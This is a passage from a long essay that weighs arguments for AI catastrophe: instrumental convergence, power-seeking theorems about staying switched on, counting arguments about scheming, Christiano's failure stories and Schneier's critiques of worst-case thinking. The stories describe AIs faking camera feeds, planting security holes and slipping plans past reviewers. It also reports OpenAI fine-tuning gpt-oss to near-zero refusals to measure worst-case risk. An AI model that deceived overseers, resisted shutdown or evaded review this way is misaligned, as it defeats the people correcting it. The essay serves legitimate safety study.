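The middle of the book is nevertheless a scenario, in which a company called Galvanic trains a system called Sable that escapes and eventually ends human life. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would go differently. They use the story to make the ending imaginable, but they believe in that ending for other reasons. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book contains no clean list of premises and no theory that data could refute. Refuting the Sable story would indeed not refute the thesis. But the thesis includes the factual claim that methods like today's produce systems whose preferences are very different from ours, and people can look for evidence about that.

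### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

A system with strange preferences could still be harmless. The usual reason for thinking otherwise is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom developed in 2012. The argument has roughly this form:

1. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a highly capable agent could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
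2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives, keeps its goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources.
3. Capable agents tend to do what makes success more likely.
4. So many capable agents, with very different final goals, will probably pursue these same means.

Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to gather physical resources without limit and to remove anything that might interfere. Both reasons apply to people, who are a physical resource and might interfere.

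Gallow objects to the step from the second line to the fourth. Being a billionaire would help with most of Gallow's aims, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the effort and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit of the money. If an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind first would delay the delivery. Some people answer that such detours would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants. This seems only partly right, because failure is bad for almost any plan, and a more capable agent should fail less often.

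Thorstad accepts that money is useful for many of his goals, but says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to cause a catastrophe. Most people like being paid a salary, few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The argument for existential risk works only if agents would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

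A defender can answer that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about other people and the law, and an AI system might not. That is fair, but instrumental convergence then explains only why a system without those concerns would be dangerous, not why we should expect a system to lack them.

### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace some of this informal reasoning with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). In a simple example of the idea, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on, pass through a junction and settle in one of three other states, A, B or C. It cares only about where it ends up. The rewards for the four final states are independent random draws from the same distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1.

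Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so switching off is optimal one time in four and staying on is optimal the other three. With *n* other states instead of three, staying on is optimal with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99. The agent stays on because the best reward is usually in a state it can reach only by staying on, so it needs no fear of death or survival instinct.

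The theorem defines "most reward functions" by counting, so it doesn't require random draws. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 4 in six of these, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues call such a complete set of reshufflings an orbit. An action is better for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting rewards, it is better under at least as many reshufflings as it is worse.

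Every reshuffling counts equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it. If a developer assigns the highest reward to being off, the optimal agent will switch off every time, regardless of the 18 reshufflings that favor staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

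They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it for a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V\** is the highest total reward obtainable from *s* onwards, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards. The average is over possible reward functions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of ¾, the average of the largest of three draws.

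The proofs assume a finite set of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal for its reward function. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, which in the small case means that the on branch contains a relabelled copy of the off branch, plus more. The agent's patience also matters. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare the reward for off with the reward for the junction, and it would be equally likely to choose either.

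Under these assumptions, the results apply beyond toy examples. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, including many unrelated to the game's real score. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising long-run average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

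In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their version covers a broad class of decision-makers that someone can redirect from one goal to another by changing a setting, including any that choose by the expected utility of outcomes. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner writes that the theory predicts power-seeking by real trained systems insofar as they optimise their training reward.

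Turner came to doubt that condition. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, he has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. During training, reward adjusts the network to strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. A model rewarded for solving puzzles might end up with an interest in puzzles, or just a collection of useful tricks, and no concern for reward. Although the mathematics of the 2021 paper is still correct, Turner has said that he sometimes imagines retracting it, because readers may treat a result about optimal policies as a forecast of what training produces.

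### How much the mathematics supports

Thorstad's objection to the theorem can be applied to the small case by replacing the single off state with five sleeping states, in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never wake. The eight final states are now equally likely to be best, so going to sleep is optimal five times in eight. Thorstad calls his version of this Dreamland and thinks it leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad options. If they accept the result, developers could make most agents harmless by giving them enough sleeping states to choose from. If they say a sensible agent would see all the sleeping states as much the same, their argument depends on claims about what the agent values and no longer just on counting states.

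I think the second option is better than Thorstad allows, since the world outside a computer plausibly contains more differences worth caring about than a sleeping program does. But that is a claim about the agent's values, and much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to hold without one.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is compatible with the three-in-four result. Off and A have even odds against each other, but staying on does better than Off because it keeps A, B and C all available. In sequences of decisions, however, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, along with biases towards keeping one's desires and leaving less to chance.

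Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. A new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by living than by dying. Sia might also care about how she spends her time, and prefer calculating π without interruption to stopping to dismantle humanity. The biases Gallow does find can be small. In one example, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

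The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He treats power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually qualifies, because a living agent can achieve whatever a dead one would by choosing to do nothing.

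Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of ½, with the rest at ⅙ each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome, scoring it 0 and the others 1, expects a score of 1 from the first option and ⅚ from the second. An agent that only wants one outcome, scoring it 1 and the others 0, expects ⅓ from the first and ½ from the second. The two agents prefer different options, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

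This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because an agent with nearly any goals would want to be able to bring about nearly any outcome. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-total control than about one surrounded by strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and takes substantial resources. One agent's power, in his sense, also needn't reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict starts when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

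Gallow and Tarsney both study agents with random goals, but neither claims that real AI systems will have such goals. Anyone who uses their results to argue for catastrophe has to support that claim separately.

### From most possible systems to the one people build

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the form of the inference. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. When the argument is applied to AI, the space is all possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival.

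Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2020 interview. He argued that the proportion of possible systems that are dangerous is weak evidence about the one people will build, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Most conceivable arrangements of steel and concrete across a river would fall down, yet most bridges that people build stay up. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the AI argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to find by chance. Both arguments overlook that the process involved, whether training or natural selection, doesn't draw at random.

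Defenders can reply that bridge builders have advantages that AI developers lack. An engineer can calculate the load on each beam, and a bridge that stands under a heavy test load will usually stand under traffic. AI developers select systems by how they behave during training, and Christiano's influence-seeking systems would pass that test, whereas a bridge can't recognise an inspection and try to defeat it. This reply weakens the analogy considerably, but it shows only that good behaviour in training is compatible with several outcomes. Defenders still need a reason to think that the bad ones are likely.

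Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that counting can't supply that reason. They target the counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. On this argument, we should expect schemers because far more goals are open to them than to non-schemers. Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers elsewhere. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but in practice networks learn to add.

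This is not because bad solutions are impossible to reach. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately found networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on new data. Some were close neighbours of a network that ordinary training had produced, which got 98.5% of new cases right. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility deserves equal probability. That assumption can give almost any answer, depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the assumption gives any event a 50% chance.

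Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, so he argued for counting possible settings of those numbers, or programs, rather than functions. A simple rule uses few of the numbers and the rest can vary, so many settings implement it. Counting this way predicts that networks will learn general rules such as addition. The parody fails, so a counting argument for scheming might still work.

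Whether the argument works depends on which kinds of system are simple. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggests that a program with a slot for its goal, filled with random data, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Any such goal would also fit the training data, because a sufficiently capable schemer gives the right answers until training ends. Byrnes concedes that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, perhaps only slightly. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate slot for a goal. In their view, a goal is a summary of a system's behaviour, so there is no list of goals for training to pick from. Hubinger himself says that nobody understands the space of network settings well enough to do the count properly.

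One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting adds to an argument that already relies on simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess near 60% is very safe. The same reviewer criticises the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which explains unwanted goals by saying that there are many ways to perform well in training. In the experiment with the agent that ignored a moved coin, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. Countless bizarre rules would have fitted those extra examples, but the agent learned the intended one. This is encouraging about simple agents, though they could not have faked good behaviour.

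Grace addresses the same gap by considering how AI systems might learn human values. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of a description of human values could lead to a future that repeats a single moment endlessly. Grace compares this to forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory. Systems that learn faces from many photographs rarely make that mistake. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors might be no larger than the differences between people's values. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values it was shown, since its real values could be almost anything.

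### Possible, likelier, or expected by default

These objections do not rule out catastrophe, because none of the critics shows that a highly capable agent with open-ended goals and no concern for people is impossible. Such an agent would often have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources.

Under certain conditions, a general argument can also support a higher probability that an AI system will seek power. If developers learn that a system makes long-range plans, has goals that nobody chose, and has a realistic chance of near-total control, Tarsney's results give them a reason to expect it to seek power, even if they can't name its goals or guess its plan. That reason gets weaker the more evenly people, companies and other AI systems share power, and the more evidence there is that the system cares about what happens to people.

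Expecting disaster by default also requires assuming that training usually fails to produce goals people could live with. Neither the theorem nor any count so far establishes this. It could still be true, and Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. If there were good evidence that a system was both far more capable than people and working against them, people could be as confident of losing to it as an amateur is of losing to Carlsen, even without a list of moves. Evidence that a system is working against people has to come from studying how training shapes goals.

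## Failure stories as tests of a safety plan

Most proposals for avoiding misalignment work only if neural networks learn certain kinds of things or generalise in certain ways, and nobody knows whether much more capable networks will. Paul Christiano wants a training method that would work whatever networks learn and however they generalise. In *My research methodology* (2021), he assumes that training goes as badly as it plausibly could, and he rejects a proposed method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it fails.

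This combines the two styles of argument, because the starting assumption is very general but each test is a small, detailed scenario about one algorithm. Christiano most wants to avoid egregious misalignment, his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. A method also fails if systems trained with it can't compete with systems trained without it, since developers would then have a strong reason not to use it.

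### Propose, break, repair

The work follows a loop:

1. Propose a training method that might prevent egregious misalignment.
2. Tell a story in which the method produces a system that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
3. Add detail until the story either holds together or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story holds, repair the method or find another. If it collapses, look for a different story.
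5. If nobody can find a story, describe the method more precisely, which usually makes failures easier to find. If a precise method still survives, build it and see how it works in practice.

Christiano's simplest example is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and controls some motors. It has a model that predicts what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans that people would rate highly.

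In the failure story, the predictive model eventually predicts events better than the people rating the videos can. Some plans then gain influence in ways those people can't see, and the AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real outcome, so a search for high ratings finds a plan that fakes the video, even if nobody gave the AI a goal of deceiving people.

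Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. He needed only to find it plausible to reject the method, and he checked that by adding detail. In one version, the AI is designing a computing cluster and chooses settings that leave a security hole its engineers don't understand. It then sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, who corrupts the tests of the cluster's speed. Each added detail is another place where the story could turn out to be implausible. This version would fail, for example, if the engineers had a way to measure speed that no attacker could reach.

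One fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. In Christiano's story of how this fails, an AI learns from vast amounts of video to predict events off camera, such as what code a distant computer is running. The assistants can't reach this knowledge because the learning process is too large to split into pieces they could check. Relying on the AI's model brings back the problem of faked videos, but people who refuse to rely on it fall behind their competitors.

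The next repair, imitative generalization, changes training to search for a model that people can understand, perhaps with help, and use to make the same predictions themselves, rather than accepting any model that predicts well. People could then work out whether a good-looking video came from a hacked camera.

In Christiano's first story against this method, the AI models the world as atoms. It reads the camera data directly off the simulated atoms and never learns how atoms make up people or computers. The search favours simple models, and describing people would complicate this one without improving its predictions. The resulting model predicts every pixel but doesn't help people with the things they care about.

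This story turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, and no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains itself. But the AI doesn't need to simulate every atom. It could summarise the world in concepts that are simpler than ours or alien to us, and translating them into human concepts would still add complexity without adding accuracy. Christiano found no contradiction in this version, so he went back to repairing the method. Adding detail removed the physical impossibility but not the underlying problem, which is that accurate prediction alone gives an AI no reason to use human concepts.

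One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that such a model was useless to them and have the AI search again. They might, in which case the story would need a reason why the next model is no better, or why rejecting model after model is impractical.

### What one story refutes

Another reader put the search in logical form. Researchers are looking for a method *m* that is safe in every plausible world *w*:

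$$\exists m\ \forall w\ \ \text{Safe}(m, w)$$

A failure story refutes the claim that a method is safe in every plausible world by describing one in which it isn't. Researchers can then add that world to a list, look for a method that is safe in all the listed worlds, and try to find a plausible world in which the new method fails. Computer scientists use the same procedure to generate programs automatically, because a short list of hard cases is much easier to handle than every case at once.

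The story doesn't show that every other method would fail, and it is weak evidence of how probable a disaster is. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the world could be, and method A fails in one of them while method B fails in 99. One failure story is enough to reject either method, although B is 99 times as likely to fail.

Christiano keeps these questions separate. He rejects human feedback as a worst-case solution. But in the discussion below his post, he thought it far more likely than one of his critics did that "winging it" with improvised methods would work until early AI systems had changed the whole situation.

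Failing to find a failure story is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers may have missed something. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best he hopes for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to break the method, followed by a great deal of practical work.

### How plausible is plausible enough?

The test depends on which stories count as plausible. Christiano calls a story plausible if some way of filling in the details seems to fit everything he knows, and he presumes that a story is plausible until someone shows otherwise. One commenter pointed out that a looser standard would turn the method into a search for anything logically possible, while a stricter one would reduce it to checking that failure isn't the most likely outcome. Christiano saw no need for a firm line, as long as the remaining stories become less plausible as the methods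 improve.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the approach but doubted that he could use it, because he had a story that seemed to defeat every method. In the story, the developers overlook some circumstance that later arises. Their AI has learned a rule that works in every circumstance they thought of but fails in this one. People can never think of everything, so this could happen with any method.

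Christiano replied that Shah's story was only a beginning, because it still had to explain why this rule, in this circumstance, leads the AI to kill people. He would ask what the network had learned, and whether training would have favoured something else that performed better. He conceded that nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time, so at some point a researcher has to judge that a story is detailed enough. Shah answered that he didn't yet share the intuitions needed to make that judgment.

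Two competent researchers could use failure stories to test the same safety method and disagree about the result, which is a serious weakness in a test. Researchers who accept failure stories too easily will throw away good methods, and those who are too strict about them may pass a dangerous one.

Critics also object that real networks don't simulate atoms or reason neatly from axioms. Christiano answers that capable networks will probably do similar things, and that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. He knew of no method that relied on complexity to succeed. Still, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, acknowledges that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", though the approach lets its researchers consider many ideas quickly.

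### Six reasons to assume the worst

Christiano wants a method that works in general, but people have other reasons for assuming the worst. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguished six of them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He thought researchers often confused them, and that each called for a different reply to the objection "that's far-fetched". Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested asking whether a given reason is about what will happen or about where to direct effort.

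The clearest reason to expect the worst case is that an opponent may be looking for it. Suppose an AI that wants to cause harm has 1,000 plans for doing so, and its human reviewers can catch 990 of them. If the AI picked a plan at random, the reviewers would stop it 99% of the time. An AI that is looking for a way past them will use one of the other ten. Calling such a plan far-fetched doesn't answer this argument, because the plan would be a strange random choice, but a capable system is searching for exactly such plans. A critic has to argue that no system is searching for such plans, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard to find.

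Things may also go badly without an opponent if most of the available options are bad, which is true of the goals training could produce, according to counting arguments. Training isn't an opponent, so if half the systems it might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about 50%, and removing most of the bad ones would raise that chance a lot. In this case, one can reply to the critic that the bad outcome isn't far-fetched and that the two sides should argue about how common it is. Shlegeris admitted that he had confused this case with the opponent case until just before he wrote the post.

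The distinction matters for Christiano's stories. When an AI searches for highly rated plans, the rarity of deceptive plans offers little protection, because a strong search will find them. But whether training produces a model built from alien concepts depends on what training tends to find, so a researcher estimating that risk needs to know how often training would produce such a model.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped with the post, added a point about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans. Shlegeris doesn't answer the critic here, but he could reasonably reply that planners often find their own failures far-fetched beforehand, so it is better to look at how similar projects turned out. This is a reason to expect a worse result than planned, but not the worst possible one.

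The other reasons for assuming the worst are about how to direct research effort, and someone can accept them while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely. One is that a solution that works under pessimistic assumptions will also work in easier conditions, which is why cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Similarly, researchers may design a training method on the assumption that they have no tools for looking inside a network, to have an alternative if those tools fail. They can agree that this assumption is surprisingly bleak and still say that a solution would work whatever the facts turn out to be. They should add that nobody has yet convinced them that the assumption makes the problem impossible.

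Another reason is that many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios just as plausible. If each of 100 failures had an independent chance of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. So this particular failure probably won't happen, but it's worth somebody's time to prevent it along with the others.

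The remaining reason is marginal impact, meaning how much difference a little extra work would make. Let *x* be the amount of progress on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. Shlegeris suggests that the probability of a good outcome, *p*, might follow a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)$$

The slope *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. A project that adds 0.1 to *x* would therefore raise the chance of a good outcome by about 2.5 percentage points if that chance was 50%, but by only about 0.1 points if it was 1% or 99%.

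Someone who thinks things will probably go well should therefore pay extra attention to worlds that are worse than they expect, while someone who expects disaster should work on worlds that are better than they expect. So this reason supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who are fairly optimistic. If a critic calls a pessimistic scenario far-fetched, these optimists can agree and reply that their work would make the most difference in that scenario.

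The probability of each world also matters. Suppose a researcher gives a 95% chance to an easy world where the risk of disaster is 1%, and a 5% chance to a hard world where it is 50%. For each small unit of progress, work that helps only in the hard world gains 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, while work that helps only in the easy world gains 0.95 × 0.0099, or about 0.0094. The hard world is the better target even though it's 19 times less likely. The easy world would be the better target if the hard world's probability were below about 4%.

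Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, liked the illustration but didn't think it gave a reason to favor worlds with a 50% risk over others. If everyone else is working on those and nobody is working on worlds with a 90% risk, the next researcher may do more good by working on the 90% worlds. Progress may also be easier where the risk is 10%. Some work, such as training new researchers, is useful whatever the risk.

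### When the worst case is too hard

Steinhardt mainly disagreed about whether worst-case problems have solutions. He expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible", and thought many assumptions based on experiments would hold all the way to human-level AI. He had written his doctoral thesis about worst-case assumptions, and thought researchers should choose them carefully because they usually make a problem much harder.

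Steinhardt's example was a project at Redwood Research to make a language model behave reliably even when an adversary chooses its inputs. He expected that the techniques of the time could not make the model fully reliable, and thought that even a fairly restricted adversary would succeed if the model had to stay useful. He still supported the project because he expected the researchers to learn from trying. He had once worked on a similar problem with images and considered the time well spent, even though he failed completely.

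Other researchers replied that the worst case is often easier to think about, since they can concentrate on the worst input instead of estimating how common every input is. This is true, but it doesn't make an acceptable solution easier to find. The option with the least bad worst case may be easy to find and still be terrible. A solution that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, so it can't be easier to find than one that only has to be acceptable on average.

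A better reply is that the difficulty depends on the goal. No forecaster can be right in the worst case, because an adversary who knows the forecast can arrange the opposite. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random among a fixed group of advisers can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best of them in the long run. Building a robot that doesn't deliberately kill its owner might be a similarly modest goal.

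Christiano makes a related comparison with software. He wouldn't expect an engineer to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case, but he thinks a programmer should be able to write a program that unpacks any file, however malicious, without letting the file's author record everything typed on the computer. Recording keystrokes is so different from unpacking files that people can hope to rule it out completely. If egregious misalignment is like that failure, a solution that works even in the worst case may exist. The comparison doesn't show that it is, and nobody had a design for an AI that was secure in the same way.

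In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He thought a failed search would probably still identify simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable. If one story defeated every method he could think of, he might add an explicit assumption about the world that ruled the story out. This makes the task easier, but the method's safety then depends on the assumption being true.

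By 2026 ARC still worried about failures that people couldn't find, but it now wanted to estimate how often they would happen. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that testers may never find an input that causes a catastrophe if such inputs are extremely rare. For example, if one input in a billion causes a failure, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, but a system that handles a billion requests a day would fail about once a day.

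Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Researchers would record structure as it forms in a network during training, use it to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the network to make that probability small. They would calculate the probability without assuming that the network's unseen behaviour resembles what they have observed.

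Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's internal numbers could be scrambled in the same way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. This failure story is part of why ARC wants to watch the network's structure form during training.

ARC can already estimate the average output of some simple networks with random internal numbers more efficiently than by running them on sample inputs. Trained networks are much harder because they are far from random. Winer hopes to treat a trained network as a typical member of some narrower family, which would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one. But he writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. This approach is a partial concession to Steinhardt's point about how hard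 worst-case problems are.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The plan works only if every surprising behaviour of a computer program has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It must also be feasible to find such explanations for neural networks, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

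The 10% can't be compared directly with the earlier 25–50%, because the 2021 figure was for a method that nobody could break on paper, while the new one is for a specific technical achievement with a deadline. Christiano's reason for pursuing it is close to Shlegeris's marginal-impact argument. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup for that case. He estimates that the next few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

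### Measuring a worst case

For some risks, a developer can create the bad case and test it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back, so a test of the released version is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the attacker's role.

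They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

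The benchmark was OpenAI's "High" level of capability. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, o3, below the High level in both biology and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss narrowly beat o3 on one and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two did about equally well. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field.

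This was a worst-case estimate for a particular attacker, and it has the same asymmetry as a failure story. If the retrained model had reached the High level, that one experiment would have refuted the claim that nobody could make gpt-oss that dangerous. Because the model fell short, the experiment shows only that OpenAI's attempt wasn't enough. The best attacker could do at least as well as OpenAI did, and we can treat OpenAI's score as a limit only if we assume that nobody will do much better.

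Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why someone might get more out of the model than they did. Their training data was small and left out many skills, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Repeated attempts would also help. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

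Wallace and colleagues also asked how much danger the release would add beyond that of the open models people could already download. They judged that it would add little, because on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They hadn't retrained the other models in the same way, so they were probably underestimating what an attacker could do with those. But this reasoning can mislead when many developers use it. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release appearing to add much.

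## The case against giving either much weight

People use failure scenarios and general worst-case arguments to help prevent a catastrophe. Sceptics reply that both can lead to bad decisions, and some of their best objections come from the literature on terrorism.

### Defending against a film plot

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, the security expert Schneier (2005) accused American officials of defending against specific film plots instead of the broad threat of terrorism. After bombers attacked the London Underground, officials in America began searching people entering the subway. This kind of security, he wrote, "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions guarding subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money, and guarding the subway may have led them to choose the bus. He wanted more spending on finding terrorists, cutting off their funds and responding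 to emergencies, which helps whatever the terrorists are planning.

An AI company could make the same mistake. Suppose it reads a scenario about an engineered virus and trains its model to refuse questions about virology. Someone who wants to kill a lot of people could ask for help attacking a power grid instead. Blocking one of ten routes prevents a tenth of the attacks if attackers choose a route at random and never change their minds, but it prevents none if they can switch freely.

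The objection therefore depends on how easily an attacker can switch. Schneier's *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* treats switching targets as effortless. That understates the difficulty for most human groups, because people who have spent two years learning to grow viruses can't easily start again as hackers. Switching might be closer to effortless for a misaligned AI system, since one model can have both skills.

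Some hazards can't change in response to defences. Schneier's 2005 essay included a line about hurricanes, but a reader commenting on his post *Movie-Plot Threats* (2005) pointed out that terrorists can change their plans and the weather can't. Schneier agreed and asked his editors to delete the line. Much of Christiano's 2019 story also describes hazards that don't adapt in this way. For example, a police force that suppresses complaints to improve its figures isn't looking for a way around anyone's defences, so a better measure of crime would help.

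### Four complaints about worst cases

Five years later, Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking* raised four objections to imagining the worst outcome and then acting "as if it were a certainty".

One objection is that worst-case thinking is only half of a cost-benefit analysis. Someone who wants to ban a medical AI model because it might help a terrorist should also count the patients it would help to treat. This is a good objection to many proposed laws, but a weaker one to worst-case tests. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible to find out what an attacker could do, and the company could still weigh the result against the benefits of releasing the model.

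Schneier also thought that worst-case thinking begs the question by requiring anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible. No AI company could prove that about its next model. Christiano's method comes close to this rule, since he presumes that a failure story is plausible until someone shows otherwise. That is reasonable when researchers are choosing which idea to work on, because they may lose only some months of work if they wrongly reject a good one, but a government that used the same rule to approve products would ban nearly everything.

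The next complaint is that worst-case thinking can support any policy or its opposite. A nuclear power station could melt down, but without it the country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Similarly, if the United States pauses AI development, China might build a dangerous system first, and if it doesn't, an American system might escape control. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that this repeats the cost-benefit complaint. The contradiction goes away once someone weighs the downsides of both choices and the likelihood of each disaster.

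Schneier's last complaint is that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because people fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. One example is the argument that because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, it could do anything. The complaint is also fair when someone applies the chess analogy to a system whose abilities nobody has measured.

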